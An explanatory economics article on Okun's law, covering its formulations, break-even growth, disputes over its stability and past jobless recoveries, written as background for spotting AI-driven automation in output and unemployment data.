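# Output growth without job growth as a sign of AI-driven automation

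## What is Okun's law, and why do output and unemployment move together?

Unemployment normally falls when an economy's output grows faster than usual and rises when output grows more slowly. Economists call this pattern Okun's law, after Arthur Okun, who measured it in 1962. If AI did the work of many people, output could grow quickly while jobs stalled or unemployment rose, so a lasting break in this pattern might show that AI is replacing labor.

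The idea most interests people who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. A key example in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is an economy in which the need for labor no longer limits output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models possible paths toward such an economy through 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, AI raises the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from its ordinary monthly changes. The paper assigns no probability to either scenario.

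Some economists think they can already see faint signs of output growing without jobs. Fortune (2026) reported on an analysis by Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group. He found that white-collar employment in US finance, insurance, information and professional services peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, then fell slightly while real output kept rising. He considers AI a plausible contributor but acknowledges that the data cannot isolate its effect.

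### Measuring output and joblessness

Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a period, adjusted for price changes. The US government publishes it every quarter and usually quotes growth at an annualized rate, which is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace. A rise of 0.5 percent in one quarter is about 2 percent annualized. Economists of Okun's time used gross national product (GNP), which covers production by a country's residents wherever they are. The two differ little for the United States.

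The unemployment rate comes from monthly interviews with a sample of households, which began in 1940. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* counts anyone who did any work for pay or profit in the survey week as employed, whatever else they did that week. A laid-off accountant who delivered parcels on Monday and spent the other four days applying for accounting jobs therefore counts as employed.

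People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work, and have actively looked for work in the previous four weeks. Sending a résumé or calling an employer counts as an active search, but just reading job advertisements does not, because it cannot by itself connect the reader with an employer. The only people exempt from the search requirement are those on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed.

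Everyone else is outside the labor force. Most are students, retired people or people with family duties, but some wanted work and gave up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calls some of them discouraged workers, meaning they have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them or none they would qualify for. The unemployment rate leaves them out because they have not looked for work in the last four weeks, even if they want a job. The rate can therefore fall without anyone finding a job. If 5 people in a labor force of 100 are unemployed and 2 of them stop looking, the rate drops from 5 percent to about 3.1 percent (3 out of 98). This is a serious gap for anyone watching for the effects of AI, since a worker whose occupation has disappeared has more reason than most to stop looking.

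News reports often use unemployment insurance claims or the monthly count of new jobs in place of the unemployment rate, but neither is a good substitute. Claims leave out new entrants to the labor force, the self-employed and people whose benefits have run out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that only about a third of unemployed people received regular benefits in the decade before 2015. The jobs figure comes from a separate survey of about 160,000 business establishments, which Macmillan's *Measuring Joblessness* describes as a second measure of total employment. That survey counts payroll jobs, so it counts a person with two jobs twice and leaves out the self-employed.

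### Okun's 1962 paper

Okun was working on a political problem. The Council of Economic Advisers wanted to persuade President Kennedy to stimulate the economy and argued that actual output was far below what the country could produce, according to the encyclopedia entry *Okun's Law*. To make that case, the council needed a number for potential output, the output an economy can sustain with normal use of its workers and capital. Potential output can't be observed. According to Clark's *Potential GNP in the United States, 1948-1980*, the council assumed that the economy had been at potential in mid-1955, when unemployment was about 4 percent, and that potential had grown by 3.5 percent a year after that.

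Okun's paper, "Potential GNP: Its Measurement and Significance", linked potential output to the unemployment rate. He used unemployment as a proxy for all slack in the economy, including idle machines and short working weeks, and estimated how much output was lost with each extra percentage point of unemployment.

He estimated the link in several ways. In one, he took 55 quarterly observations from 1947 to 1960 and related the change in the unemployment rate to the percentage growth of real GNP in the same quarter. Unemployment rose by 0.30 point in a quarter with no growth, and each extra percent of GNP lowered it by 0.30 point. In another he related the level of unemployment to the gap between actual GNP and a trial path for potential. Owyang and Sekhposyan (2012) give the results: unemployment of 3.72 percent when the gap was zero, and 0.36 point more for each percent by which output fell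 short. Turned upside down, the two slopes imply that a point of unemployment costs 3.3 or 2.8 percent of output. Okun settled on a little over three. In the rounded form that the encyclopedia entry gives,

$$P = A\,[1 + 0.03\,(U - 4)]$$

where $P$ is potential output, $A$ is actual output and $U$ is the unemployment rate in percent. With unemployment at 7 percent, potential output is 9 percent above actual output.

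Inverting the 0.30 slope to get 3.3 is the weak step, and Plosser and Schwert objected to it in 1979, as Owyang and Sekhposyan recount. Unless the points fit perfectly, the least-squares line that predicts unemployment from output differs from the one that predicts output from unemployment. The product of the two slopes equals the square of the correlation. Okun's quarterly changes had a correlation of 0.79, so the line that predicts output has a slope of 0.79² / 0.30, or about 2.1. The same data thus associate a point of unemployment with either 2.1 or 3.3 percent of output, depending on which variable one wants to predict. Looking for signs of AI-driven automation means predicting unemployment from output growth, so the slope to use is 0.30 rather than the famous three percent.

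### Three ways to write the law

Economists use three versions. The simplest, the difference form, relates changes to growth:

$$\Delta u_t = a - b\,g_t + e_t$$

Here $\Delta u_t$ is the change in the unemployment rate over period $t$, in percentage points, and $g_t$ is real output growth over the same period, in percent. The intercept $a$ is how much the unemployment rate would rise if output did not grow. The Okun coefficient is the change in the unemployment rate that goes with one extra point of output growth. It is negative, and $b$ is its absolute value. The Okun residual, $e_t$, is the actual change in the unemployment rate minus the change that the law predicts. A break in the law would show up as residuals that stay positive for a long time.

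The gap form relates levels:

$$u_t = u^* + \beta\,G_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad G_t = 100 \times \frac{Y^*_t - Y_t}{Y^*_t}$$

$Y_t$ is actual output, $Y^*_t$ is potential output, and $G_t$ is the shortfall as a percentage of potential. $u^*$ is the unemployment rate at which the shortfall is zero (Okun's 3.72), $\beta$ is the slope (his 0.36), and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error term. This form is closer to the theory, but it is harder to use because $u^*$ and $Y^*_t$ must both be estimated.

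The difference form follows from the gap form. The shortfall changes by roughly $g^* - g_t$ each period, where $g^*$ is the growth rate of potential output. If $u^*$ stays constant, then apart from the error, $\Delta u_t = \beta g^* - \beta g_t$. This is the difference form with $b = \beta$ and $a = \beta g^*$, so the intercept depends on the growth rate of potential output.

The dynamic form allows for delay:

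$$\Delta u_t = a - b_0 g_t - b_1 g_{t-1} - b_2 g_{t-2} + c_1 \Delta u_{t-1} + c_2 \Delta u_{t-2} + e_t$$

The terms with $t-1$ and $t-2$ are output growth and unemployment changes one and two quarters earlier. The coefficients $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ measure how strongly growth in each quarter affects unemployment now, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ measure how much past changes in unemployment carry over into the current change. One extra percentage point of growth in a single quarter eventually lowers the unemployment rate by $(b_0 + b_1 + b_2)/(1 - c_1 - c_2)$ percentage points.

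Unemployment lags output because firms are slow to hire and fire. The San Francisco Fed's *Interpreting Deviations from Okun's Law* explains that a firm that loses customers first cuts hours and runs its plant below capacity, and only later cuts staff. Suppose output shrinks in the winter quarter and bounces back in the spring. Firms are still laying people off in the spring because of the winter decline, so unemployment rises during a quarter of strong growth. The difference form, which uses only the spring's growth, then leaves a large residual. The dynamic form leaves a much smaller one because it includes the winter, so it is worth running before concluding from the difference form that the relationship has broken.

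Coefficients also depend on the unit of growth, and this trips people up. The Cleveland Fed's *Reconciling Recent Strong Output Growth with Rising Unemployment* (2026), from one of the regional banks of the US central bank, puts the drop in unemployment at 0.067 point for each extra point of annualized quarterly growth, on data from 1948 to 2022. This looks tiny beside Okun's 0.30. But an extra point of annualized growth in one quarter is only about a quarter of a percent of output. If growth runs one point higher for a whole year, the effect arrives four times:

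$$4 \times 0.067 \approx 0.27$$

That annual coefficient is close to Okun's quarterly figure because his growth rates were not annualized. Regressions on annual data usually give a larger coefficient, since a year includes more of the delayed effect of output on unemployment.

### Break-even growth

How fast must output grow just to keep unemployment where it is? Set $\Delta u_t$ and the residual to zero in the difference form, and the answer is the intercept divided by the slope:

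$$g^{BE} = \frac{a}{b}$$

Okun's quarterly estimates give a break-even growth rate, at which unemployment holds steady, of 0.30 / 0.30, or 1 percent a quarter. That is about 4 percent a year. *Output trends and Okun's law* (Schnabel 2002) used the difference form in much the same way to estimate trend growth in a sample of industrial countries. Schnabel found the results mostly reasonable, provided that he allowed for shifts in the Okun coefficients and in structural unemployment.

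If the labor force grows by 0.5 percent a year, employment has to grow by 0.5 percent to hold the unemployment rate steady. If output per hour also rises by 1.5 percent and hours per worker stay constant, those workers produce 2 percent more, and customers have to buy 2 percent more. Break-even growth is therefore roughly labor force growth plus productivity growth. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth and the Unemployment Rate* similarly explains that if potential output grows by about 2.5 percent a year, GDP has to grow faster than that before unemployment falls.

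Write $n$ for labor force growth and $\lambda$ for trend growth in labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. Then

$$a = b\,(n + \lambda)$$

If $\lambda$ rises by one point, $a$ rises by $b$ points. The slope $b$ measures how unemployment responds to growth above or below break-even, and a faster productivity trend raises the break-even point without changing that response. On a graph with output growth on the horizontal axis and the change in unemployment on the vertical axis, the whole line shifts to the right and keeps its slope.

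The table gives a worked example with an annual slope of 0.27 and labor force growth of 0.5 percent a year. All figures are in percent or percentage points a year.

| Case | Trend productivity growth | Break-even growth | Intercept | Output growth | Change in unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.54 | 3.0 | −0.27 |
| Faster productivity, same output growth | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 3.0 | +0.14 |
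| Faster productivity, output keeps pace | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 4.5 | −0.27 |

With the old trend, 3 percent growth lowers unemployment from, say, 4.4 percent to about 4.1 percent. After productivity growth doubles, unemployment rises slightly with the same 3 percent growth. But if spending grows fast enough to absorb the extra output, as in the last row, unemployment falls as much as before. Faster productivity growth raises unemployment only when output doesn't grow fast enough to match it.

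Suppose a forecaster does not know that the trend has changed and keeps using the old intercept. For 3 percent growth, the old line predicts that unemployment will fall by 0.27 point, but it actually rises by 0.14. For 4.5 percent growth, the line predicts a fall of 0.68, but unemployment actually falls by 0.27. The residual is about 0.41 point in both cases, which is the slope times the 1.5-point rise in productivity growth. So the residual reflects the productivity shift whether or not anyone has a harder time finding work, and its size does not depend on whether AI or something else caused the shift. Even a doubling of the productivity trend, which would be an enormous event in economic history, moves the residual by less than half a point a year.

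### Why unemployment moves less than output

It would be natural to guess that 1 percent less output means 1 percent fewer workers and about one more point of unemployment. Okun found that this was badly wrong, as an article from Brookings, the Washington research institute, points out. An identity shows where the rest of the change goes:

$$Y = \frac{Y}{H} \times \frac{H}{E} \times \frac{E}{L} \times \frac{L}{N} \times N$$

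Output ($Y$) equals productivity ($Y/H$) times hours per worker ($H/E$) times the employment rate ($E/L$) times the participation rate ($L/N$) times the adult population ($N$), where $H$ is total hours worked, $E$ is the number of employed people and $L$ is the labor force. The employment rate is one minus the unemployment rate. The equation always holds because everything but $Y$ cancels. For small changes, the growth rates of the five terms add up to the growth rate of output.

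In a slump all the terms except population tend to fall together. Firms keep trained workers they expect to need again, and those workers have less to do, so output per hour drops. Overtime disappears and some full-time workers go part-time. Discouraged workers leave the labor force, which lowers participation and keeps them out of the unemployment count. In the usual textbook breakdown of Okun's ratio, a 3 percent rise in output comes from lower unemployment (about 1 percent), higher participation (half a percent), longer hours (half a percent) and higher productivity (1 percent).

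These shares describe ordinary business cycles, in which productivity rises because demand has recovered and underused staff are busy again. The identity allows the shares to change. If productivity rose because a program took over part of the work, the $Y/H$ term could account for all of the growth in output while total hours stayed flat.

### Two kinds of divergence

Output growth can diverge from the labor market in two ways. In an unemployment divergence, unemployment rises or fails to fall even though output growth exceeds its break-even rate. In an employment divergence, output grows but the number of jobs or hours worked does not, whatever happens to unemployment. The Cleveland Fed makes the same distinction in discussing recent American data, treating strong output with weak job growth as a matter of productivity and strong output with rising unemployment as a matter of Okun's law.

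Output can diverge from employment without diverging from unemployment. If AI displaces a million office workers and they retire early or go back to school, output grows and hours worked stagnate, but the unemployment rate stays flat. The same thing happens without AI when a population ages or immigration stops, because the labor force stops growing and a country needs no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. In 2025 American employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month on average, yet the unemployment rate, as Fortune noted, rose only from 4 percent to 4.4 percent. Conversely, when many people enter the labor force at once, unemployment can rise even while employment grows at a healthy rate, because the newcomers need time to find work.

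The break-even growth rate used to define an unemployment divergence has to come from earlier data. If it were computed from the current year's own labor force and productivity figures, output growth above that rate would, by the identity, come with lower unemployment unless hours per worker had risen. A divergence would then be close to impossible, however many people AI had displaced, because the productivity figure would already reflect the displacement. When the rate comes from earlier data, an unemployment divergence is a departure from the trend of those years, and its strength as evidence depends on how steady the old relationship was.

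## How stable has the relationship been?

Economists disagree about how stable the relationship has been. Laurence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani argue in *Okun's Law: Fit at 50?* (2016) that it has "earned its name" as a law. Meyer and Tasci argue in *An Unstable Okun's Law, Not the Best Rule of Thumb* (2012) that it has too many exceptions to be much use even as a rule of thumb. The two papers estimate nearly the same line but disagree about whether a single line can describe the whole postwar period. Using annual American data from 1948 to 2011, Meyer and Tasci found that output had to grow by more than 3.4 percent a year for unemployment to fall. Ball, Leigh and Loungani fitted the same equation to data through 2013 and found an intercept of 1.32 and a slope of 0.40, which imply a break-even growth rate of 3.3 percent.

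### The case for a stable law

Ball, Leigh and Loungani estimated the gap form and the difference form on annual and quarterly data. For the gap form, they estimated potential output and normal unemployment with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which fits a smooth curve to a data series. The researcher chooses how smooth the curve is, and a more flexible curve follows the data more closely, which makes the gaps smaller.

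The table gives their American results. Quarterly growth is not annualized. Where an equation includes the two previous quarters, the coefficient is the sum for all three quarters. R² is the share of the variation in unemployment that the equation accounts for, and the typical residual is the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Equation, US data 1948–2013 | Okun coefficient | R² | Typical residual |
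|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, gap form, flexible trend | −0.42 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Annual, gap form, stiffer trend | −0.37 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Annual, difference form | −0.40 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Quarterly, gap form, two lags | −0.51 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Quarterly, difference form, no lags | −0.29 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Quarterly, difference form, two lags | −0.44 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

Their best evidence is a rerun of Okun's own regression. Without lags, his equation gives a coefficient of −0.31 on data from 1948 to 1960, as published by 1965, and −0.29 on data through 2013. With two lags, it gives −0.44 for both periods. The usual textbook figure is now a fall in unemployment of about half a point for each extra percent of output, compared with Okun's 0.3, and nearly all of that difference comes from counting the delayed effect.

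Ball, Leigh and Loungani also tested whether the coefficient changed over time. In the quarterly gap form it was −0.48 before 1984 and −0.62 after. They then ran Donald Andrews's test, which tries every plausible break date, picks the one where the two periods differ most, and adjusts for having searched. The largest break came in 2003, with a coefficient of −0.48 before it and −0.78 after, and the test firmly rejected a constant coefficient. They still call a constant coefficient a good approximation, because letting it change raises R² only from 0.87 to 0.89.

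That argument is weaker than it looks. R² averages over 66 years, most of them before the break, so it is barely affected by a rise of about 60 percent in the coefficient near the end. That recent period is the one that matters to anyone using the law today. The constant-coefficient equation accounts for 4.3 points of the 5.5-point rise in unemployment between late 2006 and late 2009. The three economists also seem to have shifted a little, from calling the relationship "strong and stable" in the 2013 version to only "fairly stable" in the revision.

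They blame many reported failures on misreadings of the law, though they accept that unemployment after 2011 fell further than it allows, because so many people left the labor force. Their treatment of the 2008–2009 recession shows what they mean by a misreading. Across 19 countries, the fall in output from peak to trough had no correlation with the rise in unemployment. But the recessions lasted anywhere from two to seven quarters. Adding up the difference form over a recession of $T$ quarters gives

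$$\sum \Delta u = aT - b\sum g$$

Potential output keeps growing during a slump, so if two countries lose the same amount of output, the one with the longer recession should end up with more unemployment. Adding the length of the recession, $T$, to the equation raises R² from zero to 0.54. Using each country's own coefficients raises it to 0.76, although those coefficients were estimated on data from 1980 to 2013, which include the recession. Germany still does not fit, because the predicted change in its unemployment rate was a rise of 2 percentage points, and the rate fell by 0.3.

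### Rolling windows and the case against

Meyer and Tasci's main tool is the rolling window. With quarterly data and a ten-year window it works like this:

1. Take the first 40 quarters and pair each quarter's change in unemployment with that quarter's output growth.
2. Fit a least-squares line through the 40 points and record its slope and intercept.
3. Drop the oldest quarter, add the next one and fit the line again.
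4. Repeat to the end of the data and plot the slopes and intercepts over time.

The slopes Meyer and Tasci plot vary widely over time, whereas a stable Okun's law would produce a roughly flat line. The break-even rate drops in the mid-1980s and dips sharply in the early 2000s, when the ten-year window contained no recession. Meyer and Tasci also tried other measures, but the relationship remained unstable. When they replaced GDP with gross domestic income, which adds up what people and firms earn from production and should in principle equal GDP, the slope still changed sign in the late 1990s. Replacing the unemployment rate with the share of adults who have jobs worked no better. Three estimates of the output and unemployment gaps gave slopes that kept their sign but varied a good deal, both over time and from one estimate to another.

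Some of this movement is bound to appear even if the law never changes. The uncertainty of an estimated slope is roughly

$$\text{standard error of } b \approx \frac{\sigma_e}{s_g\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the typical residual, $s_g$ is the standard deviation of output growth within the window and $T$ is the number of quarters. In a calm expansion output grows at nearly the same pace every quarter, so $s_g$ is small and the points give little idea of how steep the line should be.

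Suppose the true quarterly slope is 0.29 and the typical residual is 0.25 point. If growth has a standard deviation of 1 percent, as it might in a window with a deep recession, 40 quarters of data give a standard error of about 0.04 for the slope. If growth varies half as much, the standard error doubles to 0.08. With that lower variation and only 12 quarters, it is 0.14, and an estimate anywhere from zero to almost 0.6 would be unremarkable. The break-even rate is even less reliable, because calculating it involves dividing by the noisy slope. Errors in measuring GDP also flatten the estimated line, especially when true growth hardly varies, because they then make up much of the measured variation.

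Neighboring windows also share 39 of their 40 quarters, so a severe recession affects the estimates for ten years and then drops out. The resulting curve can look like a slow change in the economy. Ball, Leigh and Loungani object to rolling windows partly because the estimated instability depends so heavily on the window's width.

Edward Knotek of the Kansas City Fed found in *How Useful Is Okun's Law?* (2007) that the coefficient is more negative when the estimation window contains more recession quarters. He also tried the dynamic form of the law, which includes lagged terms. According to Meyer and Tasci, this did not make the relationship stable, but the Cleveland Fed notes that it did make forecasts more accurate.

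However, the steeper slope in recessions is at least partly real. When Ball, Leigh and Loungani let the law differ between recessions and expansions, the quarterly difference form gave a coefficient of −0.25 in expansions and −0.54 in recessions. For the first quarter of 2009, their basic equation estimated a 0.7-point rise in unemployment and the version with recession terms estimated 1.3 points, while the actual rise was 1.4 points.

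There are good economic reasons for the difference between expansions and recessions. A deep loss of sales forces layoffs that a mild one does not, and layoffs accumulate over several quarters. Because the layoffs come late, the plotted points for a business cycle form a loop instead of a line. San Francisco Fed economists found this pattern in both first-release and revised data. Meyer and Tasci point out that unemployment can only fall so far in long expansions, because some people are always between jobs. The gap form, which uses how far output has fallen rather than how fast it is falling, shows a much smaller difference, with coefficients of −0.47 in expansions and −0.59 in recessions.

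A weak or even positive slope in a calm stretch is poor evidence that the relationship has changed, which matters for interpreting the Cleveland Fed's recent three-year windows. Meyer and Tasci's examples of individual years are stronger evidence. In 2009 output shrank by 0.5 percent and unemployment rose by 3.0 points. In 2011 output grew by only 1.6 percent, yet unemployment fell from 9.1 to 8.3 percent. With a slope of 0.4 and their break-even growth rate of 3.4 percent, Okun's law predicts that unemployment would rise by about 1.6 points in 2009 and 0.7 points in 2011. The actual change was roughly a point and a half above the prediction in 2009 and a point and a half below it in 2011.

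### Kitov's near-perfect law

Ivan Kitov goes much further than Ball, Leigh and Loungani. In *Okun's law revisited. Is there structural unemployment in developed countries?* (2011), he claimed that growth explains unemployment in large rich countries so well that no structural unemployment remains. He uses GDP per head, which removes population growth from the break-even rate, and lets the coefficients change at certain dates.

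Kitov and Kitov (2021), in *The link between unemployment and real economic growth in developed countries*, attribute most of these breaks to changes in how agencies define GDP. They compare them to switching from kilometers to miles at a border. Their evidence is that American consumer prices and the GDP deflator, the price index used to turn GDP into real GDP, moved together until about 1979 and then drifted apart. With breaks included, their R² runs from 0.87 for Australia to 0.98 for France. For the United States they get three equations, in which $g$ is annual growth in real GDP per head:

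| Period | Equation | Break-even growth per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1979 | $\Delta u = 1.12 - 0.41\,g$ | 2.8% |
| 1979–2010 | $\Delta u = 0.90 - 0.47\,g$ | 1.9% |
| After 2010 | $\Delta u = -0.25 - 0.26\,g$ | −1.0% |

The high R² values depend heavily on how the Kitovs compute them. In 2011 Kitov matched yearly changes in unemployment, allowed one break per country, and got 0.40 for Australia. The 2021 figure of 0.87 comes from allowing three breaks and matching the level of unemployment, which moves slowly and is easier to track. The method also picks the break dates that fit best, and the US break moved from 1984 in the 2011 paper to 1979 in the later paper.

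In 2011 Kitov forecast that high unemployment in rich countries could not come down without growth well above 2 percent a year. But American unemployment fell from 9.6 percent in 2010 to 3.7 percent in 2019, while GDP per head grew by only 1.6 percent a year. Because the old coefficients had failed, the Kitovs estimated new ones. These imply that unemployment would hold steady even if GDP per head shrank by 1 percent every year, which is hard to believe as a lasting feature of any economy. The new equation matched the jump in unemployment in the second quarter of 2020, but for the third quarter it gave 5.3 percent when the actual rate was 8.8 percent.

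The Kitovs may be right that some breaks come from changes in definitions. But analysts who re-estimate the coefficients every time the old ones fail will miss any break that AI causes.

### Differences between countries

*Does One Law Fit All?* (Ball, Furceri and colleagues, 2019) estimates the annual gap form for 71 countries, using data that start as early as 1980 and end in 2015. The average coefficient is −0.4 in the 29 advanced economies and −0.2 in the 42 developing ones, with average R² values of about 0.6 and 0.3. The estimates vary widely across countries.

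| Country | Okun coefficient (annual, gap form) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | −0.93 | 0.83 |
| United States | −0.52 | 0.76 |
| Colombia | −0.44 | 0.75 |
| Germany | −0.37 | 0.50 |
| South Africa | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| Brazil | −0.24 | 0.47 |
| Mexico | −0.19 | 0.21 |
| Japan | −0.17 | 0.69 |
| Turkey | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| China | −0.02 | none |

The coefficient is the product of how much employment moves with output and how much unemployment moves with employment. For the United States, Ball, Leigh and Loungani estimate these responses at 0.67 and −0.73, which multiply to −0.49. Anything that weakens either response moves the coefficient closer to zero.

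Spanish employers have long had about a third of their workers on temporary contracts, and they can let those workers go cheaply when sales fall. Large Japanese firms traditionally keep their staff through a slump. In Switzerland, employment responds to output about as much as elsewhere, but foreign workers arrive in good times and leave in bad ones, so the labor force grows and shrinks while unemployment barely moves. "Okun's Law: Fit at 50?" finds no explanation for Austria, where unemployment responds least to output among the 20 rich countries it covers.

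Strict employment protection should also make the coefficient smaller. But across the 20 countries, the OECD's index of employment protection has no significant relationship with the coefficient, and the estimate has the wrong sign. The index may measure protection poorly. Spain scores as fairly strict because the index doesn't account for how little the authorities enforced the limits on temporary contracts.

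Informal work probably explains much of the weak link in poorer countries. Someone who loses a factory job and has no unemployment benefit may start selling food on the street, and then counts as employed. Porras-Arena and Martín-Román (2023) found that output swings affect unemployment less in Latin America than in richer economies, and that where the link is weak, downturns damage the quality of jobs instead. Colombia's close fit shows that not every middle-income country has a weak link, but Turkey's near-zero coefficient is more typical. Akusta (2025), in *Is Jobless Growth Valid in Türkiye?*, concluded that Turkish growth does reduce unemployment, but his results give no Okun coefficient because he used each sector's share of GDP, which can rise while the whole economy shrinks.

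Coefficients also change within countries, sometimes by a lot. Ball, Leigh and Loungani compared 1980–1996 with 1997–2013 and rejected a constant coefficient in annual data for 7 of 20 countries. Sweden's coefficient went from −0.70 to −0.25 and Britain's from −0.48 to −0.20, while Portugal's moved the other way, from −0.27 to −0.45. When the researchers used quarterly data and searched for the break date, they found significant breaks in 13 countries, at dates scattered from the 1980s to 2008, so a single worldwide cause doesn't fit the pattern.

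The relationship may also have weakened recently in the euro area. In *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani (2025) estimated the output gap from 118 economic series for 2001 to 2024. Each extra percent of output above potential went with 0.56 percentage points less unemployment before the Covid pandemic, but only 0.23 points less after it. The figure for the whole period is about 0.6, which can exceed both because the later data points lie in a different region of the graph. The lower figure is uncertain because the period after Covid is only a few years long, and the three economists suggest that the weakening may be temporary.

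### How much of the disagreement is about method?

Method explains a good part of the disagreement over how stable the relationship has been. Adding lags alone moves the quarterly American coefficient from −0.29 to −0.44, and estimates from short windows in calm periods swing in ways that mean little. The two sides also apply different standards, so their answers are compatible. Ball, Leigh and Loungani ask whether one line explains most of the variation over 66 years, while Meyer and Tasci ask whether a forecaster can trust the line this year. Porras and Martín-Román (2022), in *The heterogeneity of Okun's law*, pooled 1,213 published estimates and also found both real differences and effects of method. Labor market features such as self-employment and labor law account for most of the differences among the estimates, followed by researchers' choices of data and period.

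The choice of trend matters most to anyone looking for signs of AI-driven automation. A flexible trend follows the data, so it absorbs any slow and lasting change in productivity or in normal unemployment. This helps the gap form fit well, but it also makes the good fit weaker evidence that the relationship is stable. Ball, Leigh and Loungani acknowledge that high unemployment after 2008 pulled up their estimates of normal unemployment in many countries. The difference form has the opposite problem because it assumes that the trend never changes. A lasting productivity gain from AI would shift the trend, and the gap form would tend to hide that shift while the difference form would show it in full.

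The American slope seems to have steepened since the early 2000s, and it is steeper in recessions. But this causes little forecast error when growth is near break-even. Using a slope of 0.48 when the true slope is 0.78 causes an error of 0.3 point when growth is one point away from break-even, and none when growth is at break-even. Setting break-even growth one point too high causes an error of 0.4 point or more every year, whatever the growth rate. Break-even growth has clearly moved, as both Meyer and Tasci's windows and the Kitovs' equations show. It is therefore the less stable part of the law, and also the part that faster productivity growth would shift.

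### The typical size of the residual

Detecting a break in Okun's law depends on knowing how large its errors usually are. For annual American data, the best single figure for the typical error is 0.59 percentage point of unemployment, from the difference form. The gap form's errors are smaller, at 0.46 to 0.57 point, but its trends bend to fit the data. The Kitovs' equations still have an error of 0.49 point, even with three sets of coefficients. Quarterly data do not help much, because a typical quarterly error of 0.24 point adds up over four quarters to about half a point if the errors are independent, and to more if they persist.

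The figure of 0.6 is somewhat optimistic, because Ball, Leigh and Loungani measured it on the same years they used to fit the line. The residuals also persist a little. The Durbin-Watson statistic for the annual difference form is 1.47, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 between one year's residual and the next. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, the line misses by more than 0.6 point in about one year in three and by more than 1.2 points in about one year in twenty. With a slope of 0.40, a rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 3 percent a year would raise the residual by 0.6 point, the size of an ordinary year's miss.

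## When did output and jobs part ways before AI, and why?

Several times since 1990, output has grown without new jobs or fallen while employers kept their staff. Most cases of the first kind come from American recessions and recoveries, and the best cases of the second come from Europe. Economists have blamed machines for part of this, so these episodes are also a test of whether earlier automation changed Okun's law.

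### Three recoveries without jobs

The United States had three jobless recoveries in a row, in which output recovered well before employment did. The dates below come from revised official figures. The pandemic recession is included for comparison.

| Recession | Output back at its old peak | Payroll jobs back at their old peak | Unemployment at the end of the recession | Highest unemployment afterwards |
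|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1990 – March 1991 | late 1991 | early 1993 | 6.8% | 7.8% (June 1992) |
| March – November 2001 | early 2002 | early 2005 | 5.5% | 6.3% (June 2003) |
| December 2007 – June 2009 | mid-2011 | May 2014 | 9.5% | 10.0% (October 2009) |
| February – April 2020 | early 2021 | mid-2022 | 14.8% | none higher |

Before 1990, American employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a recession ended. In recoveries since then, it has grown by just under 1 percent over the same span. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) takes these figures from Galí, Smets and Wouters. The recovery after the 2001 recession is the clearest case of output growing without jobs. Real GDP grew by about 6 percent in two years while payroll employment fell. Output per hour grew by roughly 4 percent a year.

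Okun's law mostly held in these recoveries, because output grew slowly too. GDP rose by about 14 percent in the two years after the 1981–82 recession, but by only 5 or 6 percent in the two years after each of the next three. Ball, Leigh and Loungani estimated that GDP had to grow 3.3 percent a year, or nearly 7 percent over two years, to hold unemployment steady. They concluded that job growth was weak in these recoveries because output growth was weak. That fits the unemployment figures but only partly explains the weak job growth after 2001, when many people left the labor force, which kept unemployment down.

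### The productivity boom of the late 1990s

The closest precedent for a technology-driven jump in productivity is the second half of the 1990s, when firms invested heavily in computers and networks. Productivity growth in American business rose from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to between 2.5 and 3 percent. Over the same period, unemployment fell from an average of 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4.0 percent in 2000, and employers added almost 15 million payroll jobs, which suggests that faster productivity growth does not necessarily raise unemployment.

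GDP grew by about 4.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2000. Unemployment fell because spending grew even faster than the economy's capacity. Output kept pace with productivity in these years.

The boom did leave a trace in the Okun residual, though a faint one. From 1973 to 1995 GDP grew by about 2.8 percent a year and unemployment ended 0.7 point higher, so break-even growth in that period was about 2.9 percent. A forecaster who used that rate and a slope of 0.40 would have expected unemployment to fall by

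$$5 \times 0.40 \times (4.3 - 2.9) = 2.8 \text{ points}$$

over the five years. It fell by 1.6 points. The gap of 1.2 points comes to about a quarter of a point a year, less than half of the line's typical annual miss. And with Ball, Leigh and Loungani's break-even rate for the whole postwar period, the residual shrinks to less than a tenth of a point a year. So one of the largest productivity accelerations on record hardly disturbed the relationship between output and unemployment.

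### The surprise of 2009

In 2009 American unemployment rose much more than the fall in output seemed to justify. By July, the Atlanta Fed's *Unemployment rate* (2009), a blog post, was quoting the economist Brad DeLong's admission that he had been wrong. Output had fallen 1.2 percent more than he expected, which under Okun's law should have added 0.5 or 0.6 point to unemployment, but the actual rise was 1.5 points. DeLong thought evidence was mounting that the law had broken.

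*Okun's Law and the Unemployment Surprise of 2009*, by Daly and Hobijn (2010) of the San Francisco Fed, reports that unemployment rose by 3 points in 2009, twice what Okun's law predicted. GDP stayed almost flat that year while its trend rose by 3 percent. The law links each 2 percent shortfall in GDP to one extra point of unemployment, so the predicted rise was 1.5 points.

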